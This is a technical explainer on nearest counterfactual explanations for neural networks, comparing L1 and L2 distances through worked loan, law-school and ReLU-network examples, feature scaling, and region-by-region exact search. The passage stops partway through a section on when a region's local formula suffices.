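# Nearest counterfactual explanations for neural networks under L1 and L2 distance

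## What a nearest counterfactual is

A counterfactual explanation of a model's decision states how the input would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The explanation may be that the bank would have granted the loan had the applicant earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, which proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. The explanation leaves out the model's internal parameters, which may number in the millions, and gives only the applicant's income and another income at which the decision changes.

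Many counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal. For example, an income of £60,000 or a larger deposit might also have changed the decision. The nearest counterfactual is the one that makes the smallest change, which is defined only once someone chooses how to measure change.

### The problem, stated formally

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give a loan model small enough to check by hand. It takes an applicant's salary and bank balance and computes

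salary + 5 × balance − $225,000.

This number is the model's score. Suppose the bank lends if the score is zero or more. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores −$25,000, so the bank refuses. The query, written x, is the input whose decision needs explaining, here this applicant's salary and balance. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches, here the straight line on which the score is zero. A counterfactual, written x′, is any changed version of the query that gets the other decision, such as a salary of $100,000 with the same balance, or a balance of $30,000 with the same salary.

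Write h(x) for the model's decision on x, y′ for the decision the applicant wants, d for a distance and A for the set of inputs that the search may consider. A nearest counterfactual is then a solution of this problem:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ in A, subject to h(x′) = y′.

The allowed set A can hold a feature fixed, keep it within a range, restrict it to whole numbers, or exclude inputs unlike any real applicant. It can also be the whole input space, which imposes no restriction. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, start from essentially the same problem without the allowed set and describe this basic version as still widely used.

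### Four measures of a change

Let δ = x′ − x be the list of changes, one entry per feature. Four measures of its size are common in this literature. Here they are for δ = (3, 0, −4).

| Measure | Definition | Value for (3, 0, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 count | number of features changed | 2 |
| L1 distance | sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 |
| L2 distance | square root of the sum of squared changes | √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5 |
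| L-infinity distance | largest single change | 4 |

The last three are p-norms. A p-norm is calculated by raising each absolute change to the power p, adding the results, and taking the p-th root of the sum. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives L1 or L2, and letting p grow without limit gives L-infinity. The L0 count is not a p-norm, because doubling every change would double a p-norm but doesn't affect the count.

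In the loan example, the nearest counterfactual depends on the distance measure. With both features in dollars, the nearest counterfactual under L1 adds $5,000 to the balance and leaves the salary unchanged. Under L2 it adds about $4,808 to the balance and $962 to the salary. Under L-infinity it adds about $4,167 to each. All three points lie on the same boundary line. The L0 count hardly distinguishes between counterfactuals. A balance of $30,000 and a balance of $1 million are equally near under L0 because each changes one feature. In general, L1 tends to concentrate a change in few features, while L2 tends to spread it over many.

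The units of the features matter as much as the distance formula. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and asked what would have to differ for the predicted grade to be exactly average. For one student, the L2 distance on the raw numbers gave a counterfactual that raised the grade average from 3.3 to 4.4 and the exam score only from 30.5 to 31.2. Grade averages span a much smaller numerical range than exam scores, so even a huge change in grade average adds little to the distance. When they divided each feature by its standard deviation and searched again, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.0.

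Published evaluations use different distances to measure "proximity". *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, measures it with L2 when features are continuous, whereas *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses L1, so proximity figures from the two are not comparable.

### ReLU networks

The loan model is linear, so its boundary is straight, but a neural network's boundary can bend. A feed-forward network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a total z. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, the unit then outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The first layer receives the features, each later layer receives the outputs of the layer before, and a final weighted sum gives the score. Training sets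 the weights, which stay fixed while someone looking for a counterfactual varies the input.

A network with two features and two units is enough to show what happens to the boundary:

score = max(0, x₁ − 2) + max(0, x₂ − 2) − 1.

As before, a score of zero or more means yes. At the query (1, 1), both units output zero and the score is −1, which means no. The score reaches zero along the line x₁ = 3 where only the first unit is on, along x₂ = 3 where only the second is on, and along the slanted line x₁ + x₂ = 5 where both are on. The boundary therefore has three straight pieces, joined where a unit switches on or off. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear in this way, but with far more pieces. Even the small law-school network had two hidden layers of 20 units each.

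The example has two nearest counterfactuals, (3, 1) and (1, 3). Under both L1 and L2, each is at distance 2 from the query, and no counterfactual is closer.

### Closest possible worlds

Philosophers argued about ties of this kind long before counterfactuals were used to explain classifiers. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 asked what makes a sentence like "if I had struck this match, it would have lit" true when nobody struck the match. Their answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The sentence is true if, among the worlds where I strike the match, it lights in all those most similar to the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) credits an earlier statement of the idea to William Todd in 1964.

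Wachter and colleagues borrowed the "closest possible world" from this tradition, with inputs in place of worlds and a distance function in place of similarity. A philosopher starts with the if-clause and asks what would follow, whereas someone explaining a loan refusal starts with the desired outcome, a granted loan, and looks for the closest input that produces it. That input then supplies the if-clause.

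Stalnaker held that there is always a single closest world, while Lewis held that worlds can tie. Lewis's example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, was the composers Bizet and Verdi. If they had been compatriots, both might have been Italian or both French, and neither possibility seems closer to the actual world. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, observe that closest-world semantics concerns all the nearest points, while the usual tools return one. In their example, a classifier with three yes-or-no features outputs 1 if the first two are both 1 or if the third is 1. It outputs 0 for the query (1, 0, 0), and switching on either the second or the third feature changes the output to 1. The full explanation is therefore "if the second or the third had been 1", and a tool that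 returns one point gives the applicant only half of it. On models built from many decision trees, Ignatiev and colleagues found a median of 19 closest worlds per query where their enumeration finished. They used the L0 count, which takes only whole numbers and so ties easily. L1 and L2 should tie less often on continuous features, but ties are still possible, as in the two-unit network.

Lewis also doubted that there is always a closest world. Suppose a one-inch line had been longer than an inch. Whatever its length, a slightly shorter line, still over an inch, would have been closer to the actual one. The loan model has the same problem if the bank lends only when the score is strictly above zero. With the salary fixed, a balance of $30,000 is not enough. A balance of $30,001 is enough, but so is $30,000.50, which is nearer, and there is always another balance nearer still. Counterfactuals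 can approach a limiting distance but never reach it, so none is nearest. This is easy to fix by counting the boundary as a yes or asking for a small margin. The fix resembles Stalnaker's reply to Lewis that in most contexts not every minute difference counts.

Similarity is the harder problem. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that a world in which Nixon presses the nuclear button and a short circuit prevents war is far more like ours than a world with a nuclear war. An everyday notion of similarity would therefore make it false that pressing the button would have meant war. Lewis responded with a ranked list of what counts towards similarity, but counterexamples to the list followed. A formula such as L1 or L2 removes the vagueness, but it is not guaranteed to match the similarity an applicant would care about. Wachter and colleagues did not tie their definition to a particular distance.

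Wachter and colleagues name three purposes for counterfactual explanations, and the choice of distance has to suit them. A person may want to understand why the model made its decision, find grounds to contest it, or learn what would have to change for a better result in future, assuming that the model stays the same. A single nearest point may serve one of these purposes and fail another, and they recommend offering several different counterfactuals where that helps. In the 2018 journal version, *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box*, they also softened "closest possible world" in the abstract to "close possible world".

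### A claim about the model, not about the world

"With a salary of $100,000 you would have got the loan" is true of the loan model above, but it can be a very inaccurate forecast of what a raise would do. Karimi and colleagues suppose that people in the applicant's position save 30% of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to savings, and the new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 − 225,000 = 0, so the applicant needs a raise of $10,000 rather than $25,000. The forecast can also be too optimistic. In another of their examples, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends a higher site, but the higher site is also colder, and the predicted yield may not improve.

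A causal counterfactual would take these side effects into account. It requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. To evaluate "if the salary had been $85,000", one replaces the equation for salary with the fixed value $85,000 and recomputes every variable that depends on salary, including savings. The nearest-counterfactual problem does not include this recomputation, so any feature outside the change keeps its old value. Karimi and colleagues prove that making exactly the listed changes is guaranteed to bring a person to the counterfactual only if none of the changed features influences any other feature. Salary does not meet this condition because it influences savings, and most interesting features probably don't meet it either.

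Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They thought it extremely hard for a company to build an accurate one, let alone explain it to a lay audience, and possibly irrelevant. Without a causal model, a counterfactual is a narrower claim, which anyone with access to the neural network can check by running it on x′. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) counts this as an advantage over methods that explain a model by approximating its boundary, since the counterfactual rests on the model's actual predictions. That seems right, as long as readers don't take the counterfactual as advice.

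### Valid, plausible, actionable

Nearness is also easy to confuse with other properties, such as validity. A proposed counterfactual is valid if the model gives it the desired decision. An exact solution of the problem above is valid by construction, but approximate methods can return invalid counterfactuals, so evaluations such as *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) report validity as the share of proposals that are valid.

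A counterfactual is more plausible the more closely it resembles real data. When Wachter and colleagues first ran their law-school search, they put no limits on race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. The search returned −0.65 for one student and 2.02 for another. Both points produced the required output, but neither could describe a real person. The same problem occurs with images, where small changes, often too slight to see, can make a classifier assign a photograph to a different class. Computer scientists call these changes adversarial perturbations and usually treat them as attacks, but Wachter and colleagues point out that they are also counterfactuals. They conclude that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much as being close to the original input.

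A person may be unable to act on a plausible change. In a footnote, Karimi and colleagues distinguish feasible, meaning "possible to do", from plausible, meaning "possibly true, believable or realistic". If a counterfactual changes a 50-year-old applicant's age to 40, it is plausible, since the bank has many 40-year-old customers, but it is useless as advice because the applicant can't become younger. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes the usual check, which is to specify constraints on what may change and count how many counterfactuals satisfy all of them.

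In the formal problem, validity is the condition h(x′) = y′. Plausibility and actionability are optional and enter only through the allowed set A. Whether to include them depends on the purpose of the explanation. Holding age fixed makes sense for an applicant who wants to get the loan next year, but it may hide evidence from one who wants to contest the refusal, because the search can't find the smallest change that reverses the decision if that change is to age.

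## Why L1 changes few features and L2 changes many

In the loan example, the nearest counterfactual under L1 changed only the bank balance, while the one under L2 also raised the salary. A few lines of algebra explain this difference for linear models such as the loan model, and the same algebra applies within each linear piece of a ReLU network.

### The two closed forms

Suppose a model's score is w·x + b, where w lists one weight per feature and w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature. The query's score is r below the threshold. A change δ to the query adds w·δ to the score, so the query reaches the boundary when w·δ = r. The smallest such δ gives the nearest counterfactual.

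Write ‖δ‖₂ for the L2 size of a change and ‖δ‖₁ for its L1 size. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits what a change of a given L2 size can do: w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and it equals that product only when δ points in the same direction as w. Since w·δ has to equal r, ‖δ‖₂ must be at least r/‖w‖₂. Exactly one change is that short:

δ = r·w/‖w‖₂², with length r/‖w‖₂.

Under L2, each feature changes in proportion to its weight, so a feature stays the same only if its weight is exactly zero.

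Under L1, moving feature j by one unit adds at most |w_j| to the score, so a change of total size ‖δ‖₁ adds at most max|w_j| × ‖δ‖₁. The size ‖δ‖₁ must therefore be at least r/max|w_j|. Putting the whole change on the feature with the largest |w_j| reaches this minimum and leaves every other feature unchanged. That feature moves in the direction of its weight's sign.

With w = (3, 4) and r = 10, the two formulas give these answers, each measured both ways:

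| Nearest under | Change | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.8 | 2 |
| L1 | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Both changes add exactly 10 to the score. The L2 change is 12% longer than the L1 change under L1 distance, while the L1 change is 25% longer than the L2 change under L2 distance.

Under L1, each further unit of change adds the same distance however far the feature has already moved, so there is no reason to switch from the feature that raises the score most per unit. Minimizing L2 gives the same nearest point as minimizing squared L2, which grows faster the further a feature moves. Moving a feature from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared distance, but moving it from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.21. A small first step in an untouched feature adds almost nothing, so it is always better to spread the change across the features that affect the score.

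Some researchers want the change spread across many features. In *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations*, Evangelatos, Veroni and colleagues (2025) used L2 on data about attacks on internet-connected devices to encourage small, often smoother changes across all features. They suggest L1 for anyone who wants fewer features to change. Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, criticise standard work on adversarial perturbations for favouring small changes to many variables over sparse changes that a person can interpret.

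### Diamonds, discs and dual norms

The same result can be shown geometrically. The unit ball of a distance is the set of changes of size 1 or less. For two features, the L2 ball is a disc and the L1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes. If a ball centred on the query expands until it touches the decision boundary, the point of contact is the nearest counterfactual.

For w = (3, 4), the boundary is a sloping line. The disc touches the line where a radius meets it at a right angle, which is off both axes, so both features change. The diamond touches the line at its top corner, directly above the query, so only the second feature changes. If the line tilts a little, the disc's point of contact moves, but the diamond still touches at the same corner. The diamond's point of contact moves to another corner only when the line tilts past parallel to one of the diamond's sides, which happens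 when the two weights are equal in size. L1 therefore changes only one feature for almost every slope, whereas L2 does so only if the line is exactly horizontal or vertical.

Under any norm, the query has to travel a distance of r/‖w‖* to gain r. Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm of w, defined as the largest value of w·v over all changes v of size 1 or less, which is the most that one unit of change can add to the score. The query moves in the direction of a v that attains this maximum. L2 is its own dual, the dual of L1 is L-infinity, and the dual of L-infinity is L1. For w = (3, 4), the dual norms are therefore 5 for L2, 4 for L1 and 7 for L-infinity, so gaining r = 10 takes distances of 2, 2.5 and about 1.43. The L-infinity answer moves both features by about 1.43. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed form of this kind to project a point onto a plane under any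 norm, as part of work on separating two sets of points. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove the version for counterfactuals.

Otto and colleagues also point out that the direction v does not depend on the query. If a bank uses a linear model with no limits on what may change, every refused applicant can therefore get the same L1 explanation, such as "a larger balance", with only the amount differing. Under L2, the features change in the same proportions for everyone. Neither explanation identifies what was unusual about an applicant's own case. Explanations from a ReLU network vary more, because the weights differ from one linear region to the next.

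An L2 counterfactual also reveals more about the model than an L1 counterfactual. The L2 change (1.2, 1.6) gives the ratio of the weights, 3 to 4, and also the boundary, which passes through the counterfactual at a right angle to the change. The L1 change (0, 2.5) gives only one point on the boundary and shows that the second weight is at least as large as the first in absolute value. Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual is enough to recover the boundary of a linear model under any norm that, like L2, is smooth away from zero. Under L1, their procedure needs p + 1 counterfactuals for a model with p features.

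An applicant who wants to understand a linear model learns more from the L2 answer, at least if they are willing to read a long list of small numbers. A lender who wants to keep the model secret therefore has a reason to prefer L1. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, think firms are unlikely to adopt explanation methods that fail to protect their intellectual property, so the lender's preference may well matter in practice.

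### When L1 is not sparse

An L1-nearest counterfactual can also change many features. Suppose a model has 100 features, each with a weight of 1, and a shortfall of r = 10. L2 changes every feature by 0.1. Under L1, the smallest possible distance is 10, and any set of increases that adds up to 10 achieves it, whether it changes one feature by 10, two by 5 each, or all 100 by 0.1. The L2 answer is therefore also an L1-nearest counterfactual.

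When answers tie, the explanation a user sees depends on the software. An optimiser that moves from corner to corner of the set of allowed changes returns a change of 10 to a single feature, while one that works through the interior of the set may spread the change over several features. For the unrestricted linear case, Otto and colleagues describe an easy fix, which is to take any tied answer and move its whole L1 total onto one of the features it changes. However, the L1 distance does not determine which feature to keep. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) also warn, in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, that similar people may get L1 explanations based on entirely different features, because these explanations can switch abruptly between features.

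Limits on how far features can move can force the L1 counterfactual to change more of them. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4) and r = 10, if the second feature can rise by at most 1.5, it adds at most 6 to the score, and the first feature must rise by 1.33 to add the other 4. In general, the L1 counterfactual moves the feature with the largest weight to its cap, then the next largest, and so on until the total reaches r. In the model with 100 equal weights, a cap of 2 on each feature would require at least five changes, and a cap of 0.1 would require 100.

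A real model shows the same pattern. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, fitted a linear model to the law-school data and computed exact nearest counterfactuals under L1 distance with rescaled features. The data coded race as 1 for black students and 0 for everyone else. One black student had a below-average prediction and an exam score of 28.0. The nearest counterfactual changed race to 0 and raised the exam score to 31.6. Without limits on feature values, changing one feature would have been enough. Changing race raised the prediction more per unit of distance than raising the exam score did, but race could go no lower than 0, so the exam score had to rise too.

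Additional requirements have a similar effect to caps. Suppose the bank adds a second linear check that requires 2δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ 5. The old L1 answer, (0, 2.5), fails this check. The new L1 answer is (2, 1), at distance 3, which changes both features. In this example, L2 gives the same point.

Under linear constraints, there is a general limit on how many features an L1 solution needs to change. Minimising L1 distance is then a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints), once each change is split into an upward and a downward part. If such a program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the set of allowed changes. With n features, a corner is a point where n independent constraints hold exactly. Each unchanged feature supplies one of these constraints (its change equals zero), and so does each feature at its cap. The rest must come from other constraints that hold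 exactly, such as reaching the threshold. So in some optimal solution, the number of changed features below their caps is at most the number of these other constraints. With 100 features, no caps and the two checks above, two changes would be enough. L2 has no such limit. The result matters for ReLU networks because the flat faces of a linear region are also linear constraints.

Even when L1 produces short lists, the nearest counterfactual is not always the one that changes the fewest features. Russell also generated explanations from 23 features of credit data published by the scoring company FICO. For each person, the method produced a series of counterfactuals in order of L1 distance by barring changes it had already used. For one person with a "bad" rating, the nearest two changed two features each and the next two changed three each. The fifth changed only one, raising the average number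 of months in the credit file from 78 to 298. A search for the fewest changes would have ranked this one first, even though it requires the person's accounts to be nearly 25 years old on average.

### Mixing the two distances

Since L1 selects features and L2 shrinks changes, a natural compromise is to minimise a mixture of them:

α‖δ‖₁ + ½‖δ‖₂².

Statisticians call this an elastic net. The number α sets how strongly the L1 part counts. At the minimum, every changed feature must give the same amount of score for the cost of its last small step. That step costs α + |δ_j| per unit and adds |w_j| per unit, so

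|δ_j| = max(0, λ|w_j| − α),

where λ is whatever number makes the total gain equal r. Features with small weights drop out, and the rest move by less than they otherwise would for the same λ. For w = (3, 4) and r = 10, λ is (10 + 7α)/25 as long as both features change, which gives these results:

| α | Change | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2.8 | 2 |
| 1 | (1.04, 1.72) | 2.76 | 2.01 |
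| 4 | (0.56, 2.08) | 2.64 | 2.15 |
| 7.5 or more | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Adding a small L1 term therefore does not make the answer sparse. At α = 1 the change is still close to the L2 answer, and the first feature stops moving only when α reaches 7.5. With the 100 equal weights, no value of α makes the answer sparse. All the tied answers have the same L1 distance, so the L2 part decides between them, and it is smallest when all 100 features change by 0.1.

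*Latent-CF* (2020) describes a method by Van Looveren and Klaise that uses this mixture with the aim of sparse changes. *GeCo* (2021), a system for finding counterfactuals quickly, instead uses a weighted sum of L0, L1 and L-infinity, so users can penalise the number of changes directly. It takes the formula from an earlier tool, MACE, whose code fixes the weights so that only L1 remains. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) treats sparsity as a separate aim from distance, even though its distance is a form of L1. That seems sensible, because ties and caps can easily make an L1 answer change more features.

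### Putting features on one scale

The results above assume that the units of the features are fixed. With both features of the loan model in dollars, the weights are 1 for the salary and 5 for the balance, and the nearest counterfactual under L1 adds $5,000 to the balance. Recording the salary in thousands of dollars raises its weight to 1,000, since one unit is now worth $1,000, while the weight on the balance is still 5. The nearest counterfactual under L1 is now a raise of $25,000, and under L2 it is a raise of $24,999 and about 12 cents more in the bank, even though the model makes the same decisions as before. The change to the balance under L2 is negligible, so an L2 counterfactual can be sparse in practice if one feature has a much larger weight than the others.

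The usual remedy is to divide each feature's change by s_j, a measure of how much that feature varies, before computing the distance. Under L1, the nearest counterfactual then changes the feature with the largest s_j|w_j|, whose typical variation moves the score most. Under L2, it changes each feature in proportion to s_j²w_j. Measuring salary in thousands divides its s_j by 1,000 and multiplies its weight by 1,000, so the nearest counterfactual stays the same.

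There are three common choices for s_j:

- The range is the largest value minus the smallest.
- The standard deviation is the root of the average squared distance from the mean.
- The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance from the median.

For feature k, with X_ik as its value for person i, the last of these is

MAD_k = median over i of |X_ik − median of feature k|.

They can give very different results. Suppose a bank's data consists of five people with salaries of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 thousand dollars and balances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 thousand. The refused applicant can get the loan with either a $25,000 raise or $5,000 more in the bank.

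| Scale | Salary scale | Balance scale | Distance of the raise | Distance of the larger balance | L1 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 40 | 99 | 0.63 | 0.05 | balance |
| Standard deviation | 14.1 | 39.0 | 1.77 | 0.13 | balance |
| MAD | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | salary |

One rich customer greatly increases the range and standard deviation of the balance, so scaling by either makes changes to the balance add little to the distance. That customer's wealth does not inflate the MAD, which would still be 1 if the largest balance were 5 rather than 100.

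*GeCo* divides by the range and mentions the other two as alternatives when the range is unknown or unbounded. The later published version of Wachter and colleagues' paper recommends L1 divided by the MAD, and much of the field has followed. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) still uses this formula in testing whether language models can write counterfactuals for their own predictions. Russell lists the formula's advantages as sparse answers, robustness to outliers and, "in some limited sense", independence of scale. The independence is limited because multiplying a feature by a constant leaves the distances unchanged, but other transformations, such as replacing income with its logarithm, can change which counterfactual is nearest.

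The MAD also fails when more than half the people in the data share the same value of a feature. The MAD is then zero, and dividing by it makes any change to that feature count as infinitely large. This happens with nearly all yes-or-no features, and it would happen with a count of bankruptcies if most people had none. Russell therefore uses a multiple of the standard deviation for yes-or-no features. He gives the multiplier as about 1.48, which looks like a mistake. For a feature with a bell-shaped distribution, the MAD is about 0.67 standard deviations. The reciprocal of 0.67 is about 1.48, which is the right factor for the inverse weights that his program uses.

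Barocas and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the distribution of the training data is not enough to make features comparable. They imagine someone who could get credit by earning $5,000 more or by staying six months longer in the same job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, waiting is easier. If the person needs credit now and can move to a better-paid job, income is the better feature to name. The spread of incomes and job tenures among past applicants is the same in both situations, so any scale computed from it is the same too. The MAD can therefore put dollars and months on a common scale, but it doesn't measure how hard either change is for a particular applicant.

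The argument for L1 is stronger when the goal is to check data rather than to change one's circumstances. Wachter and colleagues suggest that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records. Suppose errors in different features are independent and follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails. Sets of errors with a larger scaled L1 distance are then less likely, so the L1-nearest counterfactual gives the most likely set of errors that could account for the decision. If the errors follow the normal distribution instead, the L2-nearest counterfactual does. On this interpretation, though, s_j should be the typical size of an error in the feature. The MAD measures differences between people, and incomes differ widely even if a bank records every one correctly.

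### Law students and diabetes patients

L2 on the raw features gave an inflated grade average for the law student in the previous section, and an even odder result for another student, who had an above-average prediction, an exam score of 36 and a grade average of 3.9. The counterfactual lowered the grade average to 1.2 but raised the exam score to 38.2. If higher exam scores always raise the prediction, this can't be the nearest point, because leaving the exam score at 36 would allow a smaller cut in the grade average. Either the network had learned something strange or the approximate search had missed the nearest point. After Wachter and colleagues divided each feature by its standard deviation, the counterfactual for the same student lowered the exam score to 32.3 and the grade average only to 3.8. For the other three students in the table, the grade average did not change to one decimal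 place.

So L2 gave almost sparse answers here because one feature dominated after scaling. The published version allows a cleaner comparison, with results for five students under normalised L2 and under L1 divided by the MAD, and with race restricted to 0 or 1. Each cell below gives grade average, exam score and race.

| Student | Original | Normalised L2 | L1 with MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 3.0, 34.0, 0 | 3.1, 34.0, 0 |
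| 2 | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 |
| 3 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |
| 4 | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | 2.6, 35.7, 0 | 2.4, 35.8, 0 |
| 5 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

L2 changes every student's grade average and L1 changes none of them, so each L1 explanation is one item shorter. L1 has to change the exam score more than L2 does, but never by more than an extra 0.8 of a point. This matches what the algebra predicts, though five students and three features make a small test. The two distances are also scaled differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing L1 or L2. The formula printed for normalised L2 divides squared changes by the standard deviation instead of its square, which would make the answers depend on units.

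Under both distances, race changes for both black students, which exposes the model's use of race, but not for the other three students. Russell attributes this partly to scaling. Only 6% of the people in the data identified as black, so race has a small standard deviation, about 0.24, and changing it from 0 to 1 counts as a change of more than four standard deviations. If half the students had been black, it would have counted as two. He notes that if the model's racial bias had been slightly weaker, the nearest counterfactuals might never have revealed it. Scaling by spread increases the distance added by changing a minority characteristic, so that characteristic is less likely to appear in an explanation.

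Wachter and colleagues used L1 for their other example, a network that predicts the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage. They looked for changes that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, and limited every variable to the range seen in the training data. For two women, the explanation changed only the insulin level, to 154.3 for one and 169.5 for the other. For a third, it changed the glucose concentration to 158.3 and the insulin level to 160.5. The explanations give only the new values, so a reader can't tell whether a limit forced the second change.

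In the preprint, this network has ten input variables and the distance is plain L1, while in the published version it has eight and the distance is L1 divided by the MAD. The counterfactuals are identical to the last decimal, so they probably come from the same run, but it is unclear which distance produced them. Neither version reports L2 counterfactuals for the same women, so the example shows that L1 explanations can be short on a network with several inputs, but not how much longer the L2 ones would have been.

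## Searching a ReLU network one linear region at a time

The closed forms for linear models require fixed feature weights. A ReLU network's effective weights on the input features are constant only within a linear region, a flat-sided set of inputs on which the network computes a single linear function. An exact search can therefore solve the problem separately in each region and keep the nearest counterfactual. This works in principle for any ReLU network, but there can be millions of regions.

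### From activation pattern to linear formula

The activation pattern of an input is a list with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Inputs with the same pattern go through the same additions and multiplications, so a single linear formula gives their scores.

The formula builds up layer by layer. Let W(l) and b(l) be the weights and constants of layer l, and let D(l) be a diagonal matrix with that layer's pattern on its diagonal. Multiplying the layer's totals by D(l) keeps the totals of the units that are on and replaces the rest with zero. As long as the pattern holds, the totals in layer l are A(l)x + c(l), where

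A(1) = W(1) and c(1) = b(1),

A(l) = W(l) D(l−1) A(l−1) and c(l) = W(l) D(l−1) c(l−1) + b(l).

The output layer follows the same rule, which gives the weights w and the constant b of the score.

These totals also determine the region. Each unit supplies one linear inequality, which requires its total to be at least zero if the unit is on and at most zero if it is off. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities. Croce and Hein (2018) point out in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* that running the network once on an input, with slightly more work than usual, gives both the formula and the inequalities for the region around that input.

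For example, suppose the first layer has two units with totals x₁ + x₂ + 1 and x₁ − x₂ − 1. The total of a second-layer unit is twice the first unit's output, minus three times the second unit's output, minus 1. Where the first layer's pattern is (1, 0), this total is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 1. Where the pattern is (1, 1), it is −x₁ + 5x₂ + 4. The second-layer unit switches where its total is zero. Because the total has a different formula in each region, the switching line bends where it crosses from one region to the other, at (0.25, −0.75).

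Within one region, the nearest counterfactual is the solution of a standard optimisation problem. Write the region's inequalities as Gx ≤ h. For L1, add a variable t_j for each feature and solve

minimise t₁ + … + t_n subject to −t_j ≤ δ_j ≤ t_j for every j, G(x + δ) ≤ h and w·(x + δ) + b ≥ 0.

The L1 problem is a linear program, and at its minimum each t_j equals |δ_j|. The L2 problem drops the t_j and minimises δ₁² + … + δ_n² under the last two constraints. It is a convex quadratic program, so any local minimum is also the global one. Standard solvers handle both problems efficiently, and limits on the features only add linear inequalities. Since the regions together cover the whole input space, the closest counterfactual found in any region is the nearest overall.

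### A two-unit network worked in full

Now let the same two first-layer units be the whole hidden layer of a network:

score = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 1) + max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) − 3.

Both features must stay between −2 and 2, and a score of zero or more means yes. At the query (0, 0), the totals are 1 and −1, so the pattern is (1, 0) and the score is −2. The network has four regions:

| Pattern | Region | Score in the region | Nearest under L1 | Nearest under L2 |
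|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 2 | distance 2, tied from (0, 2) to (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 1), distance 1.414 |
| (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 | 2x₁ − 3 | (1.5, 0), distance 1.5 | (1.5, 0), distance 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ − x₂ − 4 | none | none |
| (0, 0) | x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 | −3 | none | none |

The L2-nearest counterfactual is (1, 1), in the query's own region. The L1-nearest counterfactual is (1.5, 0), in the region with pattern (1, 1).

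Under L1, the nearest counterfactual lies in the other region because the score rises faster there along the x₁ axis. As x₁ rises from 0 to 1, the score rises from −2 to −1. The second unit then switches on and doubles the weight of x₁, so the score reaches zero after another 0.5, at a total distance of 1.5. In the query's own region, the score rises by at most 1 per unit of L1 distance, so reaching zero there takes a distance of at least 2.

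Using only the formula for the query's region, x₁ + x₂ − 2, and extending it beyond that region gives the right L2 answer but an L1 distance of 2, which is a third too large. One of the tied L1 answers from that formula, (2, 0), lies outside the region. It is a valid counterfactual, but the network's score there is 1, not 0, so the change is larger than it needs to be.

The example also shows how an L1 counterfactual can mislead someone trying to understand a decision. At the query, both features have a weight of 1, but at (1.5, 0), x₁ has a weight of 2 and x₂ has no effect. The explanation "x₁ would have had to be 1.5" is true, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that x₂ was irrelevant to the original score.

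### When the query's own region is enough

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give a test for when the local formula can be trusted. It compares two distances from the query, each calculated with the dual norm as in the linear case:

- The face distance is the distance to the nearest face of the region, which is the smallest value of |total|/‖weights‖* over all units.
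- The boundary distance is the distance to the decision boundary according to the local formula, r/‖w‖*.

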